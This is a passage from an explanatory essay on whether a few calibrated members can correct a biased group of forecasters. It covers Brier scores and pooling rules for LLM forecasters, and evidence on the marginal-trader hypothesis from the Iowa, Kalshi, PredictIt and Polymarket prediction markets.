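# Whether a few calibrated members can correct a biased ensemble of AI forecasters

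## What would it mean for a few good forecasters to correct a biased group?

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts whose payoff depends on a future event, and its prices serve as forecasts. Election markets have forecast well even though many of their traders were partisans whose hopes influenced their bets. *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market* (1992), by Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues, found both accurate prices and partisan bias in a small market on the 1988 US presidential race. It proposed the marginal-trader hypothesis, which holds that a few unbiased traders who regularly offer to buy or sell close to the current price set that price, so it can be right while the average trader is wrong. A more recent working paper by Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues, reported by The Jerusalem Post, attributes most price discovery on the exchange Polymarket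 to about 3% of its traders. If a few good traders can correct a market full of partisans, a few good members might also correct a group of AI models that forecast together. Some researchers are already building such groups. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) describes a platform that collects a wager with each prediction from a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind chatbots) and weights the prediction by the wager. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) reports what its authors believe is the first experiment on whether AI agents trading in a prediction market can pool their information.

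### Calibrated, accurate and biased forecasters

A probability forecast is a forecaster's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely an event is. A forecaster is calibrated when its probabilities match how often events happen, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Judging calibration requires many forecasts. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) measure it for language models by sorting forecasts into ten bins of similar probability and comparing the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened.

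A forecaster can be calibrated without being useful. Höltgen (2026) notes in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that you can learn from calibrated predictions how many events in a set will occur, but not which ones. Foster and Hart (2022) give an example in *Calibeating* where it rains on every odd day and stays dry on every even day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days. Another gives 50% every day, which is the base rate, or overall frequency of rain. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second forecaster doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

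The Brier score separates the two rain forecasters. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over questions, and lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0 and the second scores 0.25. Anyone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful reference point.

A third forecaster gives 75% on odd days and 25% on even days. This forecaster is not calibrated, since it rains on all of the "75%" days, but has a Brier score of only 0.0625, far better than that of the calibrated forecaster who always gives 50%. Foster and Hart explain this by splitting the Brier score into a calibration part, which measures how far each stated probability is from the observed frequency, and a refinement part, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among days with the same forecast. Calibration errors are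 easier to repair because someone with the track record can relabel every 75% as 100%, while relabelling a constant 50% can't separate the rainy days from the dry ones.

Language models can resemble that third forecaster. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on scientific hypotheses. Given one hypothesis that later evidence supported and one that it did not, the models ranked the supported one higher about three times in four. But their Brier scores were not significantly better than those of a forecaster who always gives the base rate. So a group needs members who are calibrated and also know something, or who are at least free of the error that the others share.

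The Brier score has another property that matters for groups. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q. The Brier score it should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster's report cannot change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when q equals p, so the forecaster expects the best score by reporting its true belief. In the standard definition from *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), a scoring rule with this property is proper, and it is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, gives the absolute difference between forecast and outcome as an example of a rule that is not proper. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 for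 reporting 0.6 and only 0.40 for reporting 1, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

Averaging forecasts reduces random error but not shared bias. Random errors point in different directions, so they partly cancel. If twenty forecasters each miss by about 0.1, independently of one another, their average will typically miss by only about 0.02. A shared bias is an error in the same direction across most of the group, so averaging doesn't remove it. If everyone is 0.3 too high, the average is too, regardless of the group's size. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) applies this point to people who consult AI before making a forecast. If they all rely on the same three to five models, the crowd's diversity shrinks toward the number of models, however many people there are.

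### How a belief becomes a price

The basic instrument of a modern prediction market is a yes/no contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Kalshi's *Placing your first trade*, a help page of the US exchange, explains that if the chance of Yes is 40%, the Yes side has an expected value of 40 cents. Anyone who thinks the chance is 40% expects to gain by buying below 40 cents and to lose by buying above it. This is why people read prices as probabilities, though how closely a price tracks traders' beliefs depends on how much money each trader brings.

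Traders can act on a belief by placing a market order, which goes through immediately at the best available price, or a limit order, which goes through only if somebody accepts the price the trader has named. The choice affects who sets the price. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) illustrates both with a Kalshi market on whether US consumer prices would rise by more than 0.3% in April 2025. Six days before the official figure came out, a Yes contract cost 32 cents and a No contract 72 cents. A market order for Yes would have gone through at 32 cents for the first $33.60, after which the buyer would have paid 33 cents. A trader who thought 32 cents was too expensive could instead have posted a limit order to buy Yes at 30 cents. Because one Yes and one No together always pay $1, that order would also have offered other traders a No contract at 70 cents, two cents below the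 previous best price.

A limit order can change the quoted price before any trade takes place. A trader who keeps posting limit orders near the current price sets the terms on which everyone else trades, and Forsythe and colleagues had this kind of trader in mind.

### Three ways to pool, and an example

A group without a market needs some other rule for turning many forecasts into one. The result is called a pool. Three simple pools recur in the research on AI forecasters:

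- The mean adds up the forecasts and divides by their number.
- The median is the middle forecast when they stand in order, or the average of the middle two. One wild forecast hardly affects it.
- The log-odds mean first turns each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), and takes the logarithm. It averages these logarithms and turns the result back into a probability. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes it as ordinary averaging on a different scale.

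The log-odds mean gives more weight to forecasts near 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.99 have a mean of about 0.75 but a log-odds mean of 0.91. The two rules give closer results for less extreme forecasts, such as 0.3 and 0.8, which have a mean of 0.55 and a log-odds mean of 0.57. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026), which uses this second example, argues that the right rule depends on where the numbers come from. The mean is correct when only one of the sources applies and nobody knows which. The log-odds mean is correct when, for instance, the sources are repeating the same evidence. If the sources have independent evidence and started from even odds, the correct rule is to multiply their odds, which gives 0.63 in the same example. None of these rules uses information about who is biased.

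In a hypothetical example, twenty forecasters answer a long series of questions, each with a true probability of 0.5. Four of them are calibrated and answer 0.5. The other sixteen are biased. In the one-sided case, all sixteen answer 0.8. In the two-sided case, nine answer 0.8 and seven answer 0.2, much as the supporters of two candidates might. The table gives the three pools with and without the four calibrated members.

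| | Mean | Median | Log-odds mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-sided, all twenty | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| One-sided, without the four | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Two-sided, all twenty | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Two-sided, without the four | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

In the one-sided case, the four calibrated members help very little. They lower the mean from 0.80 to 0.74 and leave the median unchanged. By the formula above, a pool's expected Brier score on these questions is 0.25 plus the squared distance of the pool from 0.5, which gives 0.308 for the mean, 0.313 for the log-odds mean and 0.34 for the median. Each calibrated member has an expected score of 0.25 alone, so the group would do better to use any one of their forecasts instead of the pool.

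The same four people have almost no effect when the others' biases agree, but they decide the median in the two-sided case. With them the median is 0.5, which is exactly right. Without them it is 0.8, because the nine outnumber the seven. Their forecasts lie between those of the two biased camps, so the median falls among them as long as neither camp makes up half of the group of twenty. With ten people on one side the median is already 0.65, and with eleven it is 0.8.

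In the two-sided case, the mean is nearly right, but the four good forecasters have little effect on it, since it would be 0.54 without them. An accurate forecast from a biased group is therefore not in itself evidence that a good minority corrected it, because the biases may have cancelled out. Forsythe and colleagues had to rule out this explanation for their election market before they could credit the marginal traders with its accuracy.

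*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven 2026) gives some reason to take the one-sided case seriously for AI models, although its sample of 94 questions is small. It tested fifteen language models on yes/no questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The newest models were from the generation of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which stronger models have since overtaken. The models could not search the web, and the answers became known only after their training data ended. The mean of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313 and the median 0.343, both worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would have earned. These scores nearly match the one-sided case by coincidence, but the models could not have scored worse than 0.25 just by erring in opposite directions on each question, because their mean would then have stayed near 0.5 and scored about 0.25. To do worse, they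 had to lean the same way, on balance, and be wrong.

### What correction requires

The four calibrated members of the one-sided group could still prevail if they had more influence. To bring the mean down to 0.55, they would need five sixths of the total weight, so each would have to count twenty times as much as each biased member. In a market, influence depends on having money and being willing to trade with it. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), a study of markets on whether people will achieve their own goals, stresses that correction needs informed traders who are willing to trade, and that a distortion can survive if few of them trade against it.

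Influence must also go to the right members, so outcomes have to reward accuracy. A contract that pays one dollar if an event happens does this automatically. A trader who keeps paying 80 cents for contracts that pay off half the time loses 30 cents on each, on average, and the seller gains the same amount. A group of AI models can get the same effect from a proper scoring rule, provided that the questions resolve soon enough for the scores to be useful.

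Even perfect incentives can't correct a mistake that all the members make. A weighted average with positive weights always lies between the lowest forecast and the highest. If all twenty forecasters answer 0.8, the group's forecast will be 0.8, however it distributes the weight or the money. The members' errors have to differ, and at least one member has to be free of the shared error.

Finally, the calibrated members need to recognise the questions on which they should hold out against the majority and bet heavily, or someone outside the group has to be able to identify those members. This wasn't necessary in the two-sided case, where the median came out right without anyone knowing who the calibrated four were. In the one-sided case, each of the four sees sixteen others answer 0.8 and could reasonably take that as evidence and move toward them, and then the correction disappears. It also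 doesn't help if the sixteen are equally confident and stake as much.

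## What did the Iowa election markets show about biased traders?

Forsythe and three colleagues at the University of Iowa opened the Iowa Presidential Stock Market on 1 June 1988, five months before the election between George Bush and Michael Dukakis. For legal reasons they admitted only members of the university, and 192 people put in $4,967, or about $25 each. The market's computer recorded every order and who placed it. The researchers also surveyed the traders about their politics, so they could compare traders' political preferences with their trades.

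A contract on a candidate paid $2.50 multiplied by the candidate's share of the popular vote, rather than a fixed amount if the candidate won. A price of $1.33 for Bush was therefore a forecast that he would get 53.2% of the vote. Traders could buy a bundle of one contract on every candidate for $2.50 at any time. Because the vote shares add up to 100%, the bundle always paid back exactly $2.50, so one trader's profit was another trader's loss.

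On the eve of the election, market prices implied that Bush would win 53.2% of the vote and Dukakis 45.2%. They actually won 53.2% and 45.4%. Among votes for these two candidates, prices implied a Bush lead of 8.1 percentage points, and the actual lead was 7.9. Final polls from six major organisations put that lead between 4.2 and 11.6 points, and the closest poll was off by 1.2.

The market had a small advantage in this comparison because its forecast came from the last day and the polls were a few days older. Over the days when the pollsters were interviewing, the lead implied by prices averaged about 7.0 points, an error of 0.7 to 0.95 depending on the exact dates. That error was still smaller than any individual poll's. But the mean of the six polls was 8.5 points, an error of less than 0.7, so averaging the polls would have been about as accurate as the market was on the same days.

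Traders don't seem to have just copied the polls, though. Forsythe and colleagues tested whether prices moved when a poll had an unexpected result, and they detected no effect from September onwards.

### Supporters bought their own candidate

Political scientists already knew that voters tend to expect their own side to win. In surveys before the 1980 election, 87% of people who planned to vote for Jimmy Carter expected him to win, and about 80% of people who planned to vote for Ronald Reagan expected him to win. The Iowa traders showed the same tendency even though, unlike the survey respondents, they had money at stake.

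On an average trading day, Bush's supporters as a group bought a net 1.12 Bush shares and sold a net 2.26 Dukakis shares, while Dukakis's supporters sold a net 1.59 Bush shares and bought a net 2.01 Dukakis shares. A few big spenders were not responsible for this, since on average 62% of the Bush supporters who traded were net buyers of Bush shares, and 68% of the Dukakis supporters who traded were net buyers of Dukakis shares.

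A second kind of evidence comes from interviews with traders after each presidential debate. *Wishes, expectations and actions* (Forsythe, Rietz and Ross, 1999), a survey of the Iowa markets and similar ones, reports that after the first debate, 69% of Dukakis's supporters thought he had won, compared with 19% of Bush's supporters. Traders then traded on these opinions. Within two days, those who thought Bush had won raised the proportion of Bush shares in their holdings by 4.8 percentage points, and those who thought Dukakis had won cut it by 4.0 points.

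The same survey describes a similar bias in a Canadian market on the 1993 federal election. Supporters of the New Democratic Party had 17.4% of their unhedged money in that party's contracts, compared with 4.9% for all traders.

### Who were the marginal traders?

The marginal-trader hypothesis is older than the Iowa market. Economists who studied dangerous jobs in the 1970s often assumed that wages would reflect the danger correctly as long as the "marginal" worker, whose decision to take or refuse the job sets the wage, was well informed. The claim was hard to check because nobody usually knows who the marginal worker is. Forsythe and colleagues had a record of every order, so they could define the term in a way that identified particular people.

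Forsythe and colleagues looked at the three weeks from 18 October to 7 November. They counted the days on which a trader either had a limit order accepted by another trader or ended the day with a limit order within two cents of the last price. Anyone with at least three such days was a marginal trader. Market orders did not count, because a person who accepts an offer at $1.00 might have been willing to pay $1.01 or $1.50, and the researchers could not tell which from the record. The numbers in the definition are arbitrary, but the researchers got much the same results when they varied them.

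Twenty-two traders qualified. They had invested an average of $56 each, against $21 for the other 170, so about 11% of the traders had put in roughly a quarter of the money. Their median annualised return was 9.6%, compared with zero for the others. All 22 were men, compared with 68% of the rest. They had political preferences too, and half of them favoured Bush in the first survey, compared with 43% of the other traders. Under the hypothesis, they only had to keep those preferences out of their trading.

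To check this, Forsythe and colleagues compared the two camps' net purchases, separately for marginal traders and for everyone else. The table shows the gap between the camps and its standard error (a measure of how far the gap could be off by chance), calculated from the standard errors they report for each camp.

| Net purchases per active day | By Bush supporters | By Dukakis supporters | Gap | Standard error of gap |
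| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal traders, Bush shares | +0.10 | −0.49 | 0.59 | 2.3 |
| Marginal traders, Dukakis shares | −2.21 | +0.26 | 2.47 | 2.3 |
| Other traders, Bush shares | +1.18 | −1.49 | 2.67 | 0.8 |
| Other traders, Dukakis shares | −0.84 | +2.11 | 2.95 | 0.8 |

Neither gap among the marginal traders is statistically significant, and Forsythe and colleagues concluded that these traders showed no sign of bias. From the table alone, I would conclude only that the data are too noisy to tell whether these traders were biased.

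For Dukakis shares, the marginal traders' gap was 2.47, nearly as large as the other traders' 2.95, though the true value for marginal traders could plausibly be anywhere from about −2 to 7. Both gaps are group totals, so the 22 marginal traders produced almost as large a gap as the 170 others. Marginal traders traded more shares each, which may explain part of this.

### Luck, cancelling biases or a good minority

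Forsythe and colleagues considered three explanations for the market's accuracy. One was luck, which they dismissed because they had run seven more election markets by 1992, in the United States, Germany, Denmark and Turkey, and all but one had forecast well. The exception, a market on an Illinois Senate race, had attracted little trading. The later record makes luck even less likely. Gruca and Rietz (2023) report in *Peering into the Black Box* that election-eve prices in Iowa's markets on US presidential elections have missed by an average of 1.34 percentage points since 1988.

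The second explanation Forsythe and colleagues considered was that the biases cancelled out, and their case against it is weaker. They reasoned that partisans could produce the right price if the two camps were present "in just the right numbers". Bush won 53.2% of the vote, but his supporters made up only 48.1% of traders at enrolment (Dukakis's made up 49.6%) and 46.7% by election day. Weighted by wealth, the Bush supporters' share fell from 55.2% to 49.7%. The researchers concluded that the traders did not lean towards Bush enough for cancellation to explain the price.

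This is mistaken, because traders' bets don't work like votes, and their biases can cancel even if the group doesn't resemble the electorate. Suppose that everyone starts from the same accurate forecast of 53.2% for Bush, and that wishful thinking then adds five points to the forecast of each Bush supporter and takes five points off the forecast of each Dukakis supporter. Bush's supporters then expect 58.2% for Bush, and Dukakis's supporters expect 48.2%. If Bush's supporters make up 48.1% of the group, Dukakis's supporters make up 49.6%, and the few remaining traders are unbiased, the average forecast is 53.1%, almost exactly the true result. Cancellation in this case requires two camps of about equal size and equally strong bias, and the camps in Iowa were nearly equal in size. The price could have been right for the same reason that the mean was nearly right in the earlier example of nine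 forecasters who were too high and seven who were too low.

A laboratory session in the 1999 survey by Forsythe and colleagues illustrates the difference between shared and opposing wishes. Ten traders bought and sold certificates that paid off according to a random draw, Blue with a probability of 0.3 and Green with a probability of 0.7. In some rounds every trader also received a $2 prize if Blue came up, and in others if Green came up. The prize did not depend on their trades or change the odds, but in nine of ten comparisons the certificate linked to the prize had a higher average price than in the most recent round without a prize.

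Blue's price averaged 34.0% of the two prices combined in rounds without a prize, 35.7% when everyone wanted Blue and 33.5% when everyone wanted Green. The last two average 34.6%, close to the figure without a prize. So a wish shared by the whole group moved the price slightly, and opposite wishes largely cancelled out when the experimenters averaged over rounds. They did not run a session in which traders with opposing wishes traded against each other, which would have been closer to an election.

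The long record of accurate forecasts counts somewhat against cancellation as a full explanation, because the camps would have to balance in each election. But it doesn't show that marginal traders were responsible in 1988.

### Did the marginal traders cause the accuracy?

Forsythe and colleagues identified marginal traders by their behaviour, and anyone who keeps posting orders near the price helps to set it almost by definition. This doesn't show that the price would have been worse without them. If the biases of the two camps already cancelled, the 22 marginal traders could have been posting orders around a price that would have been right anyway.

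The higher returns don't settle this either. Someone who posts limit orders usually buys a little below the going price and sells a little above it, collecting the difference from traders in more of a hurry. This can be profitable without special insight into politics.

Forsythe and colleagues also argued that marginal traders could tell real news from noise. On 52 of the 64 days without news after 1 September, these traders bought Bush shares when the price fell or sold them when it rose. On three of the four days with news, they traded in the same direction as the price. This evidence has two problems. First, Forsythe and colleagues counted a day as having news when the price moved a lot, so the definition depends on the thing it is supposed to explain. They also tried a list of events that reporters had considered important, but kept only those that came with large price changes. Second,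 limit orders automatically produce the pattern seen on days without news. When other people push the price up by accepting standing offers to sell, whoever posted those offers sells into a rising market without making any new judgement.

In the purest version of the hypothesis, marginal traders buy Dukakis shares cheaply from Bush's supporters and sell them at a higher price to Dukakis's supporters. Forsythe and colleagues pointed out that, in theory, this requires knowing how biased each camp is and how many traders belong to it. They thought it implausible that anyone in the market had such information, though some traders may have had a good enough intuitive sense of it.

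In the 1999 survey, Forsythe and colleagues acknowledged that they had "no direct test" of the hypothesis. In *Beauty is in the Eye of the Other Beholders* (2007), Schoenberg found surprisingly little evidence that better-informed traders correct everyone else's mistakes. Schoenberg also quoted a 2006 review by the Iowa researchers Berg and Rietz, which said that who the marginal traders are and why they make prices accurate "remains largely a mystery".

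A direct test would remove the good traders from a market, or add some, and measure the effect on the price. McManus and Blackwell (2010) tried adding them in *An Exploration of Market Efficiency and the Marginal Trader Hypothesis*. In three laboratory sessions with six or twelve participants, they gave some traders inside information about what a security would pay. Prices sometimes moved in the right direction, but too little and too inconsistently to reach the true value. This is a small study by a student and his teacher, and its results conflict with a better-known 1982 experiment that they describe. In that experiment, Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder told the true state to half of the traders, which is more than a small minority, and the others learned to infer it from prices.

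### People who set prices make fewer mistakes

Later work on the Iowa markets asked whether the people who set prices are more careful than the people who accept them. Oliven and Rietz (1995), in *Suckers are Born but Markets are Made*, studied the 1992 presidential vote-share market. They looked for cases where traders took one price when a better one was available for the same trade, which is a mistake whatever the trader believes about politics.

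Such mistakes were possible because traders could make every trade in two ways. A Bush share and a Clinton share together always paid $1, and the exchange would buy or sell the pair for $1 at any time. Suppose the highest bid for a Bush share is 50 cents, while somebody is selling Clinton shares at 40 cents. A trader who wants to get rid of a Bush share can sell it for 50 cents, or buy a Clinton share for 40 cents and sell the pair to the exchange for $1, which leaves them with 60 cents. Selling the Bush share directly therefore earns 10 cents less.

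Traders who accepted somebody else's price made this mistake in 37.7% of 2,039 trades. Traders who set a new best price made the equivalent mistake in 5.39% of 3,674 orders, offering worse terms than they could have had immediately. The average losses were small, at about 10 cents for the first group and 7 cents for the second. More experienced and better-educated traders were more likely to set prices, but Oliven and Rietz could not explain most of the variation in who did. The published version, *Suckers are born but markets are made* (2004), concludes that the difference between the two groups can make prices efficient even when many traders behave badly.

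The two rates are not quite comparable, though. Somebody who never checks the second route makes a mistake whenever it is cheaper, which may be often. A price-setter who never checks it makes a mistake only by posting an offer so generous that others can profit from it at once. Part of the sevenfold difference could therefore come from how the test works. More importantly, the mistakes have nothing to do with partisanship. A fervent Bush supporter could always find the cheapest way to buy Bush shares and still pay far too much for them.

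Gruca and Rietz repeated the analysis on Iowa's market on the winner of the 2020 popular vote, which had 355 active traders. The results were similar after almost three decades: 39.65% of market orders were at a worse price than necessary, and the comparable rate for orders that set a new best price was 4.08%. Limit orders that led to trades also earned more per contract than other orders, by more than the gap between buying and selling prices could explain. This partly answers the doubt about the marginal traders' returns in 1988.

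But their data also suggest that the good traders were not simply a small, distinct group. About half of the traders, 181 of the 355, set the price of at least one trade before election day. Most of the active traders made mistakes on some orders and not on others, so they did not divide neatly into rational and irrational people. Those who set prices more often tended to make fewer mistakes, but the correlation was weak, at −0.17.

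One trader in the 2020 market did have a large effect alone. This person used a computer program to exploit nearly every case in which the Biden and Trump contract prices didn't add up to $1, typically within about five seconds, and earned $186.52 in total. This kept the two prices consistent but could not make them accurate. If Biden had traded at 55 cents and Trump at 45 cents when the true chances were 75% and 25%, the prices would still have added up to $1, and the program would have had nothing to correct.

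### Similar accuracy without a market

If marginal traders make a market accurate, a group that doesn't trade should be less accurate. Blackwell and Pickford (2011), in *The wisdom of the few or the wisdom of the many?*, tested this indirectly by asking students to predict their class's average exam mark. There was no price, so nobody could influence the group's forecast by trading more than others, yet the group was about as accurate as the Iowa markets. The students' accuracy was unrelated to their academic performance, and those who predicted well on one task did not tend to predict well on another, so there seems to have been no lasting group of better forecasters who could have corrected the rest.

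Simple averaging is the obvious explanation for the students' success, and it may explain part of Iowa's success too, especially as the mean of the six polls in 1988 was about as accurate as the market. But students know a lot about their own class, an exam average may be easier to predict than an election, and there is no reason to expect students to have the strong partisan hopes that the Iowa traders had. The students' accuracy without marginal traders also doesn't show that such traders had no effect in Iowa. A market in which most traders lean the same way would be a better test, because averaging would leave the price wrong and only an unbiased minority could correct it.

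## Do a few traders set prices on today's large exchanges?

The 2024 US presidential election seemed to offer a chance to study a market whose traders leaned the same way. Through that autumn, prediction markets put Donald Trump's chances 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the leading poll-based models did. Critics blamed the traders, who were mostly young men and unrepresentative of voters. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, tested this criticism with anonymised records of individual trades on Kalshi. The records run from 4 October, when the exchange first listed election contracts, to election day on 5 November. Traders spent $338 million on contracts in that time.

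The critics were right about who the traders were, since 86% were men and half were under 30. But Crane and Strumpf also compared each trader's zip code with local election results. Weighted by money, the trading came from areas where only 28% of people voted Republican, yet 60% of the money went on positions that paid off if Republicans won. If traders had backed their neighbours' candidate, the market would have favoured Kamala Harris.

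That 60% partly follows from the price, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Trump's price on Kalshi averaged about 57 cents over the month. When one person buys a Trump contract at 57 cents and another takes the opposite side at 43 cents, 57% of the money is on Trump, whatever either of them thinks. Comparisons between groups of traders are more informative.

### Did active traders ignore politics?

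Crane and Strumpf grouped traders by how many trades they had made. In the table, "all volume" counts purchases and sales of every election contract, and "presidential spending" counts only purchases of the two main contracts, on Trump and on Harris.

| Trades made | Share of traders | Share of all volume | Share of presidential spending | Spending on Trump's side | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
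| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | 2% | 27% | −55.9% |
| 2 to 10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | 20% | 56% | −9.6% |
| 11 to 100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | 23% | 59% | −9.5% |
| 101 to 5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | 20% | 68% | −1.6% |
| Over 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | 35% | 64% | +1.5% |

People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Harris and did very badly. They may have favoured her because of the price rather than politics, since even those from Republican areas did so. Harris contracts cost about 40 cents for most of the month, and casual gamblers often overpay for cheap bets with a large payout.

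The link between trades and local votes is better evidence of partisanship. Among traders with up to ten trades, those from an area that was 10 percentage points more Republican put about 5 points more of their money on Republican positions. Among traders with more than 100 trades, the difference was 0.8 points and not statistically significant. These active traders accounted for 93% of the trading volume, so Crane and Strumpf conclude that the people who set the price were not trading on their politics. They call this the first direct confirmation of the marginal-trader hypothesis in a major election market.

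The 93% figure overstates how dominant the active traders were, because someone who buys and sells the same contracts all day adds to the volume with each trade. Active traders accounted for only 55% of the money spent on the two presidential contracts. The other 45% came from people who made 100 trades or fewer, and that share is large enough to affect a price.

A zip code is also only a rough guide to a trader's politics, and a professional trader in Manhattan may not share the neighbours' views. To check whether this mattered, Crane and Strumpf looked only at areas where more than 75% of people had voted for the same party. Among users who had made a single trade, the share of money on Republican positions was 31 percentage points higher in Republican areas than in Democratic ones. The gap was 37 points for users with two to ten trades and −2.5 points for those with more than 100. They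 also had party registrations for traders on PredictIt, an older and smaller exchange, and these closely matched the local vote.

These checks make the proxy more credible, but they can't show that it works for the few hundred people who traded most on Kalshi. The 0.8-point estimate for active traders is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 2.4, so the link with local politics could be almost half as strong as it was among casual traders.

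The result also depends on weighting traders by money, because the gap between Republican and Democratic traders disappeared only when the biggest traders counted for more. Crane and Strumpf estimated this gap by treating someone from an area that voted 80% for Trump as 0.8 of a Republican and 0.2 of a Democrat. When they counted each person equally, the gap was 5.6 points among traders with more than 100 trades and about 8 points among the casual groups, so the typical active trader was still somewhat partisan.

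Many of these big traders were not really betting on the result. About four fifths of the active group's money belonged to people who held substantial positions on both sides, and this money showed no partisan gap. Such traders are often market makers, who post limit orders both to buy and to sell, so their holdings depend largely on which offers other people accept. The active traders who put more than 90% of their money on one side did follow local politics. In areas with one dominant party, their gap was 20 points, smaller than the gaps of 31 to 37 points among comparable casual traders.

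A market maker without political bias can hold a price at the wrong level as easily as at the right one, so someone has to supply the information that makes the price accurate. Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that they can't tell where this happened. Kalshi's price closely tracked those on Polymarket, on the Betfair betting exchange and at British bookmakers, so its market makers may have copied an accurate price from elsewhere.

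### Was there a biased majority to correct?

The marginal-trader hypothesis assumes a biased average trader, but the average Kalshi trader doesn't seem to have favoured Harris. With each person counted equally under the same fractional method, Democrats put an average of 55% of their money on Republican positions and Republicans put 63%. The two larger groups of casual traders spent 56% and 59% of their money on Trump's side, close to the 57% expected from a neutral group at that price. Only the single-trade users leaned heavily towards Harris, and they accounted for 2% of the spending.

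Kalshi was therefore more like the earlier example with nine forecasters too high and seven too low than the one where all sixteen answer 0.8. Casual traders from Republican and Democratic areas leaned in different directions. These leanings may have largely cancelled out, as they may have in Iowa, leaving the active traders little to correct.

### One election is a small sample

Crane and Strumpf also compared market prices with the poll-based models of Silver Bulletin, FiveThirtyEight and The Economist. The table gives average daily Brier scores for the final month, or for the final six days for the House districts.

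| Forecaster | National race | 7 battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | – |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |
| The Economist | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |

In the national race, these scores measure little beyond how strongly each forecaster favoured Trump. Because Trump won, a constant forecast of 57% scores 0.185, the same as Kalshi. The models scored about 0.25, which is what a constant forecast of 50% gets whoever wins. If Harris had won, the 57% forecast would have scored 0.325, and the models would have looked better.

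Even if 57% was exactly the right probability, its expected Brier score was 0.245, only 0.005 better than a coin flip's. In the one election observed, it scored 0.065 better. Reliably distinguishing between the two forecasts would take hundreds of independent elections.

The state races add less evidence than the same number of independent races would. Trump won all seven battleground states, and polls often miss in the same direction in several states at once, so anyone who leaned towards Trump gained in all of them. Crane and Strumpf describe the battleground and Senate calls as "largely the same realization".

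Longer records are better evidence that election markets are unbiased. Crane and Strumpf cite a study by Eric Zitzewitz of markets from 1880 to 2025, which found no sign that prices were too high for left-leaning or right-leaning candidates. But Zitzewitz could not identify individual traders, so the study can't show whether a minority of them kept prices unbiased.

### Markets with less money

If well-funded, unbiased traders make prices accurate, markets that attract or allow less money should be less accurate. Kalshi's contracts on individual House districts fit this prediction. They opened six days before the election and attracted only $236,000 in total, compared with $10.1 million for the Senate contracts. FiveThirtyEight's model scored 0.192 on the district races and Kalshi scored 0.241 (lower is better), and Kalshi was more accurate in only four of the 24 districts. A trader who followed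 the model would have earned 58 cents for every dollar staked.

Crane and Strumpf concede that six days is too short to tell a lack of money from bad luck. Small markets are also not always less accurate. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) reports lower forecasting errors in markets with a wider spread between the best buying and selling prices, which usually means less active trading. It suggests that these niche markets attract specialists and few casual traders. A small market might therefore be accurate if its traders know the subject.

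PredictIt provides another comparison because it limited each trader to $850 per contract. Crane and Strumpf studied 962 people who had bet on Trump or Hillary Clinton there in 2016. Registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats put 36%, a gap of 22 points. On Kalshi, the estimated gap across all traders, weighted by money, was 0.6 points. Crane and Strumpf attribute the difference to the cap, which they say stopped profit-seeking traders from betting enough to outweigh the partisans.

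This is plausible, but the two gaps are not directly comparable. PredictIt's comes from individual party registrations and Kalshi's from local votes, which tend to understate differences between people. In areas with one dominant party, Kalshi's casual traders had a larger gap than PredictIt's traders. The PredictIt figure is also based on only 239 of 962 people, because most had no major-party registration on record.

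PredictIt's 2024 prices implied a 53% chance of a Trump win on average, between the models and the markets without a cap, and their Brier score of 0.219 was also between the two. This seems to support the same explanation, but the Brier score has the same problem as the others. Because Trump won, forecasters who were less confident in him were certain to score worse.

### Separating skill from luck on Polymarket

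Polymarket covers far more events, and it records every trade on a public blockchain, so researchers can follow each account. In *Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026), Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung analysed 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. Nechepurenko describes their method in detail in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026).

To tell skilled traders from lucky ones, the researchers simulated how much each account could have made by guessing. They kept the events, prices, amounts and times of its trades, but had a computer choose at random which side it took, and repeated this 10,000 times. All the account's trades on one event switched sides together, because buying "Trump wins" and selling "Harris wins" are effectively the same bet. They classed an account as skilled if its actual profit was in the top 5% of these results. The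 method reveals little about someone who made only a few bets, so the main analysis covers accounts that traded on at least ten events.

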